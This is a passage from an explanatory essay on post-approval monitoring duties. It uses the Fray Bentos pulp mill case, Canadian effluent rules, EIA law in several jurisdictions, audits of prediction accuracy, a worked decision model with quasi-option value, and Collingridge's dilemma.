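# Monitoring requirements for activities with uncertain effects: their design, their enforcement and their use for high-risk AI systems

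## What is a monitoring requirement, and which laws impose one?

A monitoring requirement is a legal duty to measure the effects of an activity after a government approves it or someone puts it into use. Environmental law attaches such duties to mines, dams and factories. Drug regulators attach them to new medicines, and the EU's AI Act contains one for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The authority has to decide whether to permit an activity before anyone can observe its effects, so it grants permission and requires someone to monitor them.

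A pulp mill at Fray Bentos, on the Uruguayan side of the river border with Argentina, is a useful first example because the two governments spent years arguing over its measurements. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes the mill as one of the largest in the world. Botnia, a Finnish-owned company, applied for a permit in March 2004. Uruguay granted it with conditions in February 2005, and the mill began operating on 9 November 2007. Botnia then sampled the River Uruguay and the mill's effluent (the waste water that leaves the plant) and reported the results to the regulator, while Uruguayan agencies and a team of Argentine scientists took their own samples. Argentina had sued before the mill opened. The International Court of Justice's judgment, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), ended the case and discusses the permit, the samples and the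 dispute over both in detail.

### From assessment to approval

Before a project of this kind goes ahead, most states demand an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of its likely effects on the environment. The details vary from country to country. The United Nations agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, which states adopted in 2023, has the steps in a clear order:

1. Screening. The authority decides whether the project needs an assessment at all.
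2. Scoping. It settles which effects the study has to cover, and which alternatives to the project.
3. Assessment. Specialists predict the effects and judge how serious they would be, counting in what other activities are already doing to the same place.
4. Mitigation. They work out measures to avoid, reduce or manage the harm.
5. Consultation. The public and the states that stand to suffer see a draft and comment on it.
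6. Report. The published version has to cover the present state of the environment, the predicted effects, the "uncertainties and gaps in knowledge", and the plans for follow-up.

Then the authority decides.

The public hearing at Fray Bentos took place in December 2004, and people from both banks of the river handed in 138 documents with questions or worries. Uruguay's environment agency finished its assessment on 11 February 2005, and the ministry approved construction three days later.

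The assessment firmly predicted that the mill would put about 200 tonnes of nitrogen and 20 tonnes of phosphorus into the river each year, roughly as much as the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people. Both substances feed algae. The river already had too much of them, and blooms, some toxic, were becoming more frequent. The agency wrote that it would be wrong to authorise any discharge that raised the level of a pollutant already at a critical level, even by an amount the company thought trivial. It still accepted the mill, provided that someone offset the increase elsewhere.

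That proviso is a condition of approval, a binding term that the authority attaches to a permit or licence. Other conditions in Uruguay's permit required the company to meet the water standards of the two countries' joint river commission, use the best available techniques as described by the European Commission, and draw up a plan for mitigation and compensation. The ministry also capped the concentration of chlorinated organic compounds in the effluent at 6 milligrams per litre. In April 2008 the company and the state water utility signed an agreement on treating the town's sewage, which was meant to reduce phosphorus in the river.

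In February 2005 the ministry could have known fairly well how many tonnes the mill would discharge and still had little idea whether a particular bay would turn green in a hot summer. The discharge was easier to predict because about 80 percent of the world's pulp already came from the same basic process, though even that forecast was too high. Uruguay put the mill's phosphorus at about 15 tonnes in 2008. It was harder to predict what would happen to the discharge in the river. Both governments agreed that the water near Fray Bentos sometimes stagnates or runs backwards, but they disagreed about what this meant for the effluent. The company's assessment used a two-dimensional model of the flow, while Argentina built a three-dimensional one using about a year of sonar readings from a range of depths. The Court saw no need to choose between them.

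### Watching the pipe and watching the river

Measurements taken after an activity begins mean little without a baseline, which is a record of conditions beforehand. Uruguay's agency sampled the river for 15 months before the mill opened, and the joint commission had nearly 15 years of more general data. Argentina called this baseline inadequate but did not dispute the claim that its own scientists had relied on it.

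The baseline mattered in the dispute over phenols, a group of toxic compounds. Argentina argued that the river had met the standard for phenols until the mill opened and had exceeded it since. But a study from 2006, a year before the mill started up, showed that phenols were already frequently above the standard, with the highest values on the Argentine side. The Court found too little evidence to blame the mill. Without the earlier samples, the later readings would have looked like strong evidence against it.

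Compliance monitoring checks whether the operator of a running plant keeps to the rules and conditions. On 9 January 2008, for example, the mill's effluent contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated organic compounds, more than double the cap. This compliance result had no legal consequence, because the permit allowed yearly averaging and the Court saw no convincing evidence of a lasting problem.

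Effects monitoring measures changes in the world that the activity may have caused. For the mill, this means sampling the river's water, sediment and fish, because compliance at the discharge pipe is weak evidence of the river's condition. In 2008, the mill's effluent averaged 0.59 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, far below the Uruguayan discharge limit of 5, while phosphorus in the river exceeded the water quality standard of 0.025 set by the same decree.

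On 4 February 2009 algae bloomed in the river. Argentina blamed the Fray Bentos mill, while Uruguay suggested sewage from carnival crowds in an Argentine town. The International Court of Justice held that Argentina had not proved that the mill caused the bloom. It also considered the mill's share of the phosphorus insignificant, which is hard to dispute because the river receives about 19,000 tonnes a year from all sources. On the record as a whole, the Court found "no conclusive evidence" that the effluent had harmed the river or its wildlife. The case therefore shows how a plant could obey every limit and still do damage that only river samples would reveal, but it is not an example of this happening.

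For that, the better evidence comes from Canada. Since 1992 the Government of Canada's *Pulp and Paper Effluent Regulations* have required mills to do both kinds of monitoring. For compliance, each mill tests its effluent for suspended solids and for matter that uses up oxygen as it rots, and checks that the effluent does not kill rainbow trout. For effects, it compares fish and bottom-dwelling invertebrates in water that receives the effluent with those in a reference area, a similar stretch of water that does not. The regulations define an effect on the fish population as a statistical difference between the two, in indicators such as growth, reproduction and survival. (A mill may instead compare places at increasing distances from the pipe, as the effluent thins out.)

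Environment and Climate Change Canada's *2023 Pulp and Paper Effluent Regulations annual report* has the results side by side for the 74 mills then subject to the rules:

| What the mills measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests within the limits for solids and oxygen-consuming matter, 2023 | over 99% |
| Effluent tests not lethal to trout, 2023 | 98.2% |
| Mills whose effluent showed effects on fish or their habitat, studies up to 2022 | 78.5% |
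| Mills whose studies showed no effects | 3% |
| Mills exempt from field studies | 18.5% |

Mills are exempt if their effluent dilutes very quickly or consists only of cooling water. About 96 percent of the mills that were required to monitor for effects found at least one.

These are national totals, and the department did not match breaches to effects mill by mill. The mills also reported the compliance figures themselves. An effect only has to be a statistical difference, so it might be too small to worry anyone. The most common finding was over-fertilisation, in which extra nutrients altered the fish and invertebrates, and the fish sometimes also had smaller reproductive organs. Even so, the tests for solids and oxygen-consuming matter have had a pass rate above 99.6 percent in every year since 2006, so occasional breaches cannot plausibly explain effects at nearly four mills in five.

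The limits themselves explain much more. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Modernization of the Pulp and Paper Effluent Regulations* (2024), officials based them on what a group of well-performing mills could achieve with the treatment systems of the late 1980s. Limits set this way reflect what the equipment could do and may not be strict enough to protect fish downstream. The regulations also set no national limit for nitrogen or phosphorus, the nutrients behind the most common effect. The department proposed such limits in 2019 and revised them in 2024, but as of May 2026 the regulations had not changed since 2018. The trout test also misses some harm, because it measures only whether the fish die. In 2023, 59 percent of the tests on invertebrates showed that the effluent slowed growth or reproduction.

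Practitioners use "follow-up" to mean everything that should happen after approval: monitoring, evaluating the results, managing the effects and telling people about them. The legal duties described below vary widely in how much of this they cover.

### The duty in international law

The Court agreed with Argentina, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had failed to inform, notify and negotiate as the river treaty required. By eleven to three, it rejected Argentina's claim that Uruguay had broken its duties to protect the river. Two paragraphs on assessment matter more to other states. In paragraph 204 the Court held that general international law now requires an EIA where an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. Paragraph 205 adds that the assessment must be done before the project goes ahead. Once the plant is running, and for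 its whole life where necessary, there must also be "continuous monitoring of its effects on the environment".

This is a broad duty of effects monitoring. Its wording does not limit it to the effects that the assessment predicted, so a state that measures only those has arguably met only part of the duty.

It also lacks detail. The International Court of Justice left the content of an EIA to each state's own law and gave even less guidance on monitoring. It did not specify what to measure, when monitoring for the life of a project is "necessary", or what a state must do if the results show harm. A reluctant government could also argue that the sentence only interprets the river treaty, since Argentina had sued under that treaty. The Court was more definite about Uruguay's duties. Uruguay had to continue monitoring the mill and make sure that the company complied, and both countries had to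 let the joint commission assess the mill's effect on the river.

The United Nations agreement on the high seas, in force since 17 January 2026, specifies much of what the Court left open, at least for the states that have joined it and for the waters and seabed that belong to no country. A state must screen a planned activity if it may have more than a minor or passing effect, or if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood". If the state approves the activity, it must publish a decision that sets out any conditions on mitigation and follow-up.

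Three articles then cover the period after approval. Article 35 requires the state to keep the activity's impacts "under surveillance", including any associated economic, social, cultural and health impacts, and to monitor them in line with the conditions of approval. Under Article 36, the state reports periodically and makes the reports public, and the treaty's scientific body may evaluate them.

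Under Article 37, the state must review its decision if it finds significant harm that the assessment did not foresee "in nature or severity", or harm that comes from a breach of the conditions. It must also notify the other parties and the public and, as appropriate, require measures against the harm, take other necessary action or halt the activity. It must then check whether the measures worked. Other states may register concerns, and the scientific body may make recommendations.

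Under the words "in nature or severity", an expected effect still counts as unforeseen if it turns out much worse than forecast. But Article 37 does not oblige the state to reconsider if the assessment predicted serious harm, the state approved the activity anyway, and the harm then occurs as predicted with every condition met. The agreement does restrict such approvals, since a state may authorise an activity only after making all reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm. The larger weakness is probably that the state which gave the permission also conducts the review, and the scientific body can only advise it.

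### The duties in Europe and North America

Two EU directives require monitoring, one for projects and one for plans. For projects, Article 8a(4) of the EIA Directive, added in 2014, requires member states to ensure that developers carry out the promised mitigation, and to determine procedures for "the monitoring of significant adverse effects on the environment". The parameters monitored and the duration of monitoring must be proportionate to the project's nature, location and size and to the significance of its effects. Authorities may rely on monitoring that other laws already require.

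Read on its own, the article appears to cover only effects that the assessment has already identified as significant, so a developer could fairly argue that it need not look for others. The preamble to the 2014 amendment supports a broader reading, because it lists identifying unforeseen significant effects as one purpose of the monitoring. A preamble can guide how a court reads an article, but it cannot itself create a duty.

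The Strategic Environmental Assessment Directive of 2001 covers plans and programmes, such as a regional transport plan or a national energy programme. Article 10 requires member states to monitor the significant environmental effects of carrying them out in order, among other things, to "identify at an early stage unforeseen adverse effects" and to be able to take remedial action. The aim of finding unforeseen effects is therefore in the directive's binding text, whereas the rule for individual projects, such as a mine or mill, mentions it only in the preamble.

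Canada's Impact Assessment Act of 2019 applies to large projects that the federal government designates. When ministers approve one, the conditions must include a follow-up programme, which the Act defines as a programme for verifying the accuracy of the impact assessment and determining how effective the mitigation measures are. The minister may add a plan for adaptive management, which is a planned cycle of acting, measuring and changing course.

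The Canadian definition is unusual in that the monitoring tests the assessment itself. If the assessors predicted that a dam would leave a trout population stable, somebody has to count the trout. Checking the mitigation separately also matters, because a good outcome might owe nothing to an expensive fish ladder, and the next developer would want to know that before building another. It is less clear whether the definition covers unforeseen effects. A programme that works through a list of predictions will miss effects nobody predicted. But "no significant effect on water quality" is also a prediction, and a wide enough set of samples can prove it wrong. The effluent regulations for pulp mills, made under a different statute, avoid the problem because they require the mill to look for any statistical difference in the fish, regardless of what an assessment predicted.

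The United States has the weakest general duty of the group. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of the foreseeable effects before they take major actions, including granting many permits. It does not generally require anyone to measure what happens afterwards. In 1989, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* that the Act sets out a procedure and does not even require an agency to adopt a complete mitigation plan.

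Any duty to monitor came from regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. For decades these required agencies, where applicable, to adopt a monitoring and enforcement programme for the mitigation they had chosen. Other monitoring was largely up to the agency. A 2024 revision went further and required agencies to publish a monitoring and compliance plan when their analysis relied on mitigation. Less than a year later, the Council withdrew all of these regulations, with effect from April 2025.

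Each agency now follows its own procedures. As of late 2026, federal environmental review carries no government-wide duty to monitor either expected or unforeseen effects. A project may still have to monitor if the agency's rules, the project's permit or another statute requires it. For example, a pulp mill that discharges into an American river needs a Clean Water Act permit and must test its effluent and report the results. This is mostly compliance monitoring, the kind that nearly every Canadian mill passes.

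## How often do predictions of a project's effects turn out to be wrong?

Researchers who reviewed completed projects found that anywhere from about a fifth to a large majority of the predictions they could check were wrong. Much of this variation comes from differences in which predictions they could check and what they counted as accurate.

Researchers use the term "audit" for a comparison of the predictions in an environmental impact statement, the published report of an environmental impact assessment (EIA), with what happened after approval. Such audits are rare. When Kuipers, Maest and colleagues set out to audit American metal mines for *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (2006), they could not find any document that compared an impact statement's predictions with the water quality that followed.

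### Predictions that nobody can check

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 UK projects that had received planning permission. Using site visits, interviews and documents, they were able to check 488 of the predictions, and judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate.

Just under 79 percent of the checkable predictions were about right, but those 383 predictions were only 44 percent of the full 865. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 44 percent, if none of the 377 unchecked predictions came true, to 88 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the checked predictions are a poor guide to the rest, because an effect that somebody bothered to measure probably differs from one that nobody did.

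Missing data was one of the main obstacles to checking predictions. For example, a prediction about how a bypass will affect newts can't be checked unless someone counts the newts before and after the road opens. Vague wording was another obstacle. A forecast that some residents may notice a little more noise is consistent with almost any noise measurement. Some effects were also not yet due. If a row of saplings is predicted to hide a quarry after fifteen years, nobody can tell after five whether it will.

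*Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) had already reported early results from eight UK projects. These results apparently came from the same research, so they are not independent confirmation. They do help to explain the vagueness, because 78 percent of 366 predictions were expressed in words, without figures.

Vague wording can also raise an accuracy score. A 1987 American audit of 239 forecasts in 29 impact statements found relatively few that were inaccurate. But only 30 percent were close to the actual result without qualification, and almost as many passed mainly because they were too vague to be shown wrong. Including a number, a place and a date in each prediction would prevent much of this.

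### How close is close enough?

The first audit to cover a whole country, published in Australia in 1991, avoided vague predictions by including only important ones that gave a number and could be tested against monitoring data. Their average accuracy was 44 percent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The 44 percent figure is an average of how close the predictions came to the real effects, not the share of predictions that came true. If closeness is the smaller number divided by the larger, a score of 44 percent means that the real effect was either a bit more than twice the forecast or a bit less than half of it. The Fray Bentos mill was forecast to discharge 20 tonnes of phosphorus a year and discharged about 15 in 2008, so that forecast would score 75 percent. An auditor sorting predictions into "accurate", "nearly accurate" and "inaccurate" might well have put it in one of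 the first two categories.

The direction of the error matters more to a regulator than the average. In the Australian audit, average accuracy was 33 percent where effects turned out worse than predicted and 53 percent where they were as predicted or milder. Part of that gap arises because exactly correct forecasts count only towards the second figure. Still, 33 percent is poor for the cases that do the damage. On the simple ratio above, it corresponds to an effect three times as large as the one predicted when the authority approved the project.

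An impact statement can also be "accurate" in a way that has little to do with effects. *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component*, written at the company that ran the Olympic Dam mine in South Australia, compares the mine's impact statement with ten years of wildlife monitoring. The statement had confirmed or predicted over 95 percent of the amphibian, reptile and bird species later recorded there, though it was less accurate on mammals. This shows that the statement was good at listing which species lived at the site, but it doesn't show that the statement correctly predicted how the mine would affect them.

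### Water at American mines

Kuipers and Maest's team studied a narrower question, whether mines kept their water as clean as promised, and found much worse results. They identified 183 major hard-rock mines, which extract metals such as gold and copper, that had operated in the United States since 1975. Federal environmental review applied to 137 of them. The researchers spent about 16 months gathering documents for 71 of these through letters, calls and library searches, then chose 25 for detailed study.

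At 19 of the 25 mines (76 percent), mining caused surface water or groundwater to exceed a water quality standard. Two more mines exceeded standards, but possibly because of the water's condition before mining. Nearly all the impact statements reviewed had predicted acceptable water quality once mitigation was in place. With some exceptions, the regulator could not have approved the mine otherwise, which gives a company and its consultants an incentive to predict good results.

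Kuipers and colleagues found that one mine, McLaughlin in California, had been correctly predicted to exceed standards. But its impact statement gave a low potential for acid drainage (acidic water that forms when certain rocks meet air and rain), which developed anyway. Earthworks, the campaign group that supported the study, was less careful in its own summary, which said that 100 percent of the mines had been predicted to comply, with a proviso about water that was already below standard.

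Many of the statements contained two forecasts, one of what might happen without mitigation and one that assumed the mitigation would work. The researchers compared both with the results:

| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines that exceeded a standard because of mining | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Of these, mines that had predicted low impacts without mitigation | 4 | 2 |
| Of these, mines that had predicted low impacts with mitigation | 11 | 10 |

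The forecasts that ignored mitigation were more accurate, partly because any more pessimistic forecast will look better at a mine that had problems. The optimistic forecasts were right at the seven mines listed as having no surface water problem, but three of those are in the California desert, which has little surface water to pollute.

Mitigation failed at 16 of the 25 mines. At nine of these, a liner leaked, an embankment failed or tailings (the ground-up waste left after processing) spilled. The companies had misjudged the chemistry of the rock at 11 mines, for example by testing samples that did not represent what they later dug up. At six, they had misjudged water conditions. They had overestimated dilution at two of those, and underestimated the size of storms at Zortman and Landusky in Montana. Some mines had more than one of these problems.

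So the most common mistake was to assume that the engineering would work as planned. *Scientific Shortcomings in Environmental Impact Statements Internationally* (Singh et al., 2020) reports a similar weakness in several countries, where impact statements often describe mitigation as effective without a clear justification. A prediction that water will stay clean depends on the liner holding, so an auditor who checks only the hydrology will miss this source of error.

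The 25 mines were not a random sample, so the results may not generalise to other mines. The researchers chose them partly because the water data were easy to get, and they acknowledged that mines with known problems tend to have more data. They tried to correct for this by including mines without notable problems. Even if none of the other 112 mines under federal review had ever exceeded a standard, the 19 mines known to have done so would still be 14 percent of the total. The true share is very probably higher, but this study does not show how much higher.

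Researchers can sometimes get a fuller sample. Warnken and Buckley (1998), in *Scientific quality of tourism environmental impact assessment*, obtained all the assessment and monitoring documents for 170 of the 175 tourism developments that went through EIA in Australia from 1979 to 1993. But even complete documents are of little use for checking predictions if nobody measured the effects.

### Surprises depend on who is looking

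Effects that no one predicted are the hardest for any system of prior approval to handle, but the audits suggest that they are rare. Wood and his co-authors found only six unpredicted impacts across their 28 projects. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, also considers it rare for an assessment to miss an impact entirely, although it describes over- and under-prediction as common.

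In *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, Morrison-Saunders (1996) recorded 75 actual impacts from six projects in Western Australia. He classed 57 percent as accurately predicted, 29 percent as inaccurately predicted and 14 percent as unexpected. Those ten or eleven unexpected impacts amount to about eight times the British rate per project. A difference that large is more likely to come from the records the researchers had, or from where they drew the line between "inaccurate" and "unexpected", than from the skill of the assessors.

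An audit's count of surprises is a minimum, because it cannot include effects that nobody predicted or measured. The open-ended searches for effects at Canada's pulp mills suggest how much a list of forecasts could miss, although some of the effects found there may have been predicted.

Errors in the audits can also make assessors look worse than they were. Of the 340 predictions that Morrison-Saunders recorded, 150 had no matching impact, in about a third of those cases because somebody had acted to prevent it. At one mineral processing plant, the first stage gave off bad smells because the pollution controls worked poorly. The assessment for the second stage identified the problem, the company installed better equipment on both stages, and the smell largely went away even though capacity doubled. An auditor who counts every predicted harm that failed to appear as a forecasting error would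 mark down assessments that helped prevent the harm.

He also objected to accuracy scores in general, because they give trivial and serious effects the same weight. An assessment with ten correct predictions about dust and one wrong prediction about an aquifer would score 91 percent, even if people drink from the aquifer.

### Do the audits justify measuring after approval?

The large audits are all at least twenty years old, and forecasting tools have improved since. More recent work tends to be narrower. An audit of the early construction years at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in England, found that the accuracy of predictions varied by type of local impact. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) audited the economic benefits predicted for coal mines in British Columbia and found that they arrived years late and fell millions short. Decision-makers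 often approve a project on the grounds that its benefits outweigh its harm, so an approval may rest on overstated benefits as well as wrong predictions of harm.

EIANZ attributes errors partly to poor baseline data and to the complexity of natural and social systems, so better models will not eliminate them. It also notes that assessment reports tend to leave out uncertainty, possibly because their writers want to appear confident and avoid challenge. An authority that reads such a report cannot easily tell a well-supported prediction from a guess.

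The decision to monitor does not depend heavily on the exact error rate. Even in the British audit, which has the most favourable figures, the average project had nearly four predictions that were demonstrably wrong and another 13 that no one could check. Nobody could have known beforehand which predictions would be wrong. This is a strong case for measuring effects after approval. The case is strongest for mitigation, because so many approvals depend on it and it failed so often at the mines. The audits also suggest where to concentrate monitoring. Of 13 American mines that were close to surface water and had rock likely to produce acid or leach contaminants, 11 exceeded a surface water standard.

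There is less evidence that measuring leads to better outcomes, because most of these audits tested forecasts and not what people did about them. The Western Australian study is the exception. Of the 75 impacts, 31 called for a response, and managers responded to 28, including 18 that the assessment had got wrong or missed. One project was a dam on a seasonal brook. The assessment predicted that lampreys, eel-like fish that swim upstream to spawn, would get past the dam by travelling overland. Managers saw that the lampreys could not do this, so they filled cracks and smoothed sharp corners on the dam wall and put up mesh to guide the fish. Later monitoring showed that these changes worked.

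That mistake was noticed in time and was cheap to repair. But six projects is a small sample, and some mistakes are harder to fix. Kuipers and colleagues concluded that mines near water with acid-forming or contaminant-leaching rock are the most likely to need permanent water treatment. Monitoring at such a mine can show that the prediction was wrong, but only after the rock has been dug up.

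## When is it better to go ahead and monitor than to wait or refuse?

Going ahead and monitoring is better than refusing when harm is likely to show up early, someone is likely to respond, and the response would prevent most of the damage. If any of these is doubtful, the authority should usually study the question first or refuse, unless the project would be worth approving even without monitoring.

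The argument for approving an activity with uncertain effects and then watching it has four premises:

1. People can learn some of the effects only by going ahead.
2. Monitoring will detect harm in time.
3. Someone will then act.
4. Acting will limit the damage.

All four premises hold fairly well for the Western Australian dam that managers altered for the lampreys, but the last one holds poorly for a mine in acid-forming rock. The argument needs all four, so an excellent sampling programme does not make up for a regulator that ignores the results.

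### A worked decision

Suppose a project has a 0.2 chance of being harmful. It brings a benefit of $10 million if it is safe and a loss of $50 million if it is harmful. Refusing it has a value of 0. Going ahead without monitoring has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, a loss of $2 million, so the authority should refuse.

Now suppose that monitoring costs 1 and that, with probability *d*, it catches the harm early enough to cut the loss from 50 to 10. The expected value of going ahead becomes

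0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × [10*d* + 50(1 − *d*)] − 1 = −3 + 8*d*

This is positive only if *d* is greater than 0.375.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 |
| Go ahead without monitoring | −2 |
| Go ahead and monitor, *d* = 0.2 | −1.4 |
| Go ahead and monitor, *d* = 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Go ahead and monitor, *d* = 1 | 5 |

Monitoring has a net benefit once *d* exceeds 0.125, because the result is then better than −2. But if *d* is between 0.125 and 0.375, the authority should still refuse the project, even though the company could truthfully say that its monitoring plan reduces the expected harm.

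The probability *d* depends on people as well as instruments. If the sampling has a 0.7 chance of detecting the harm, and the regulator then has a 0.5 chance of acting soon enough, *d* is 0.35, which is too low to justify going ahead with the project. Statistical power, the probability that a monitoring design detects a real effect of a given size, also limits *d*.

The amount of loss that a response can prevent matters just as much. If early detection could cut the loss only to 40, the value would be −3 + 2*d*, which is negative even when detection is certain. If nobody can limit the damage after detecting it, the value is −3 whatever *d* is. The authority would then do best to refuse, and going ahead without monitoring would be better than going ahead with it.

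This calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose that monitoring wrongly flags a safe project as harmful with probability *f*, and that the authority then closes the project and loses the whole benefit of 10. The value falls by 8*f*. A system that catches 70 percent of real harms but also flags 40 percent of safe projects would be worth −0.6. The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them, although the owners of a mill are seldom the people who live downstream of it.

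The result also depends on the chance of harm. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.2, *d* has to exceed 0.75. If it is 0.1, the project is worth approving even without monitoring. Authorities rarely know this number, and the documents they read may not help. *Uncertainty in EIA* (Larsen, 2022) describes a study of 22 environmental impact assessments in which 59 percent of the reports did not mention uncertainty. The study also checked the predictions in 11 of the assessments against what happened, and 29 percent were inaccurate.

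### What waiting is worth

An authority can also postpone the decision to learn more. The value of information is the increase in expected value from learning something before choosing. In the example, a study that showed for certain whether the project was harmful would let the authority approve it if it was safe and refuse it if it was not. The expected value would then be 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 0 for the best choice without the study.

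Even perfect monitoring is worth only 5, because some harm occurs before anyone can stop it and the monitoring costs 1. A conclusive study is therefore better than perfect monitoring unless the study and the delay together cost more than 3. Real studies are seldom conclusive, and the less reliable a study is, the smaller its advantage.

Delay is especially valuable when a decision cannot be reversed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced a measure of this called quasi-option value, and Claude Henry published a similar idea the same year. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the effects are uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

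Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain it in *Quasi-Option Value* with a choice over two periods. A developer can build now or leave the land alone and decide later, but cannot undo the building. The numbers above fit this model if building now earns an extra benefit, *B*, in the first period. In the second period the project is worth either 10 or −50, with the same probabilities as before, and an authority that waited will know which before it chooses.

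Building now is worth *B* − 2. Waiting is worth 8, because the authority will go ahead later only if the project is safe. It should therefore build now only if *B* is more than 10. An authority that ignored what it would learn by waiting would value waiting at 0 and build whenever *B* was more than 2, so it would wrongly build now for any *B* between 2 and 10. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two valuations of waiting, 8 − 0 = 8.

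Sometimes an irreversible project should go ahead at once, as it should here if *B* were 12. Fisher and Hanemann stress that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility lowers the value of building now, which the authority weighs against everything else. They also warn against adding quasi-option value to a finished analysis as an extra benefit. It corrects the mistake of replacing an uncertain future with its average when the decision could wait for the facts.

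All of this assumes that people will learn the facts whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Under dependent learning, only development produces the information, which strengthens the case for doing some of it. Their example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They thought that learning about environmental harm was usually independent, because biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest.

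That is right for many questions. For example, surveyors can count the lampreys in a brook before anyone builds a dam. The point is less convincing for failures like the leaking liners at the American mines, since surveying the site beforehand does little to show how well a liner will hold. But an authority can still look at liners in use at other mines. If a mine is the fiftieth of a familiar kind, people can already learn from the other 49 much of what they say they can learn "only by going ahead". The premise is much stronger for something nobody has tried anywhere.

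If someone has to build in order to learn, they must also decide how much to build. The economist A. M. Freeman assumed that any development would reveal everything, so a tiny pilot would be enough. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right amount depends on how quickly information accumulates as the development grows, and that an intermediate size may be best. For example, one salmon cage can show what waste does to the seabed underneath it, but probably not what fifty cages would do to the bay. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some results about option value need changing when the authority can choose a level between nothing and full development.

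### Precaution as a provisional decision

Under the version of the precautionary principle that states adopted at the 1992 Rio conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version does not specify which measures to take, so it does not rule out going ahead and monitoring, although people often treat the principle as the opposite of that approach.

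The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turns the principle into a procedure for provisional decisions. Officials first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as completely as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, they may apply the principle. Their options include a total ban, a research programme, a public warning and a decision not to act. They have to compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, keep the measure proportionate, and review it as the science develops. The measure has no fixed end date and lasts for as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society.

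World trade law has a similar structure for food safety and for animal and plant health. Under the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994), a country normally may not maintain a measure in these areas without sufficient scientific evidence. Where the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a country "provisionally adopt" a measure, such as blocking a suspect import, based on the information it has. The country must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". The European Commission adds that tight budgets and political priorities should not excuse long delays in finding out whether the measure was justified.

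These rules mostly concern restrictions, but their reasoning also applies to permissions that come with monitoring requirements. In both cases the authority decides on limited evidence, so it should have to gather more and be ready to revise its decision. A permit that requires monitoring but that nobody can reopen meets only the first of these requirements.

Sometimes every option carries a risk, including leaving things as they are. Ruhl and Fischman (2010) quote the law professor Holly Doremus, who argues that precaution and science then both favour small steps and "learning while doing". But in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, Doremus complains that policymakers routinely endorse adaptive management without asking whether it makes sense in the case at hand. She would use it only where it promises to improve the outcome.

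### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem with learning while doing. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify the change. Later they know about the harms, but control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now the pollution is easy to measure, but whole cities depend on cars.

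The dilemma puts two of the premises in conflict, because monitoring for longer improves the chance of detecting harm but reduces how much loss a response can prevent. In the worked example, *d* rises with every extra year of data, but the loss that remains after detection also rises gradually, from 10 towards 50. There may be no point at which the evidence is good enough and a response can still prevent enough of the loss.

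Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can find mistakes quickly and cheaply and fix them at little expense. As Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, monitoring and a constant search for errors are only part of this advice, though readers often reduce it to them. Collingridge also wanted societies to keep alternatives available and to manage how entrenched a technology becomes. A power system of many small units leaves more options open than one that relies on a few giant plants, however well the operators monitor those plants.

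Croy raises a serious difficulty for this. Being able to correct a decision costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. Yet Collingridge held that such predictions are impossible early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy concludes, more modestly, that people can usually predict something, and that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

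That seems the better position, and an authority can often act on a rough prediction. If *d* is 0.6 in the worked example, the project is worth approving as long as the chance of harm is below 0.25. The authority only needs a fair idea of whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

Regulation since 1980 has also worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law article that reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well. One reason is that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what burning fuel produces. Regulators tended to lag behind and then catch up, as they did when they made cars cleaner after millions were already on the road. According to the article, this counts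 as success only if the environment does not collapse in the meantime.

### Treating the introduction as an experiment

The philosopher van de Poel (2015) gives a more detailed answer to Collingridge in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google's computerised glasses met this definition, while a bridge of a known design does not.

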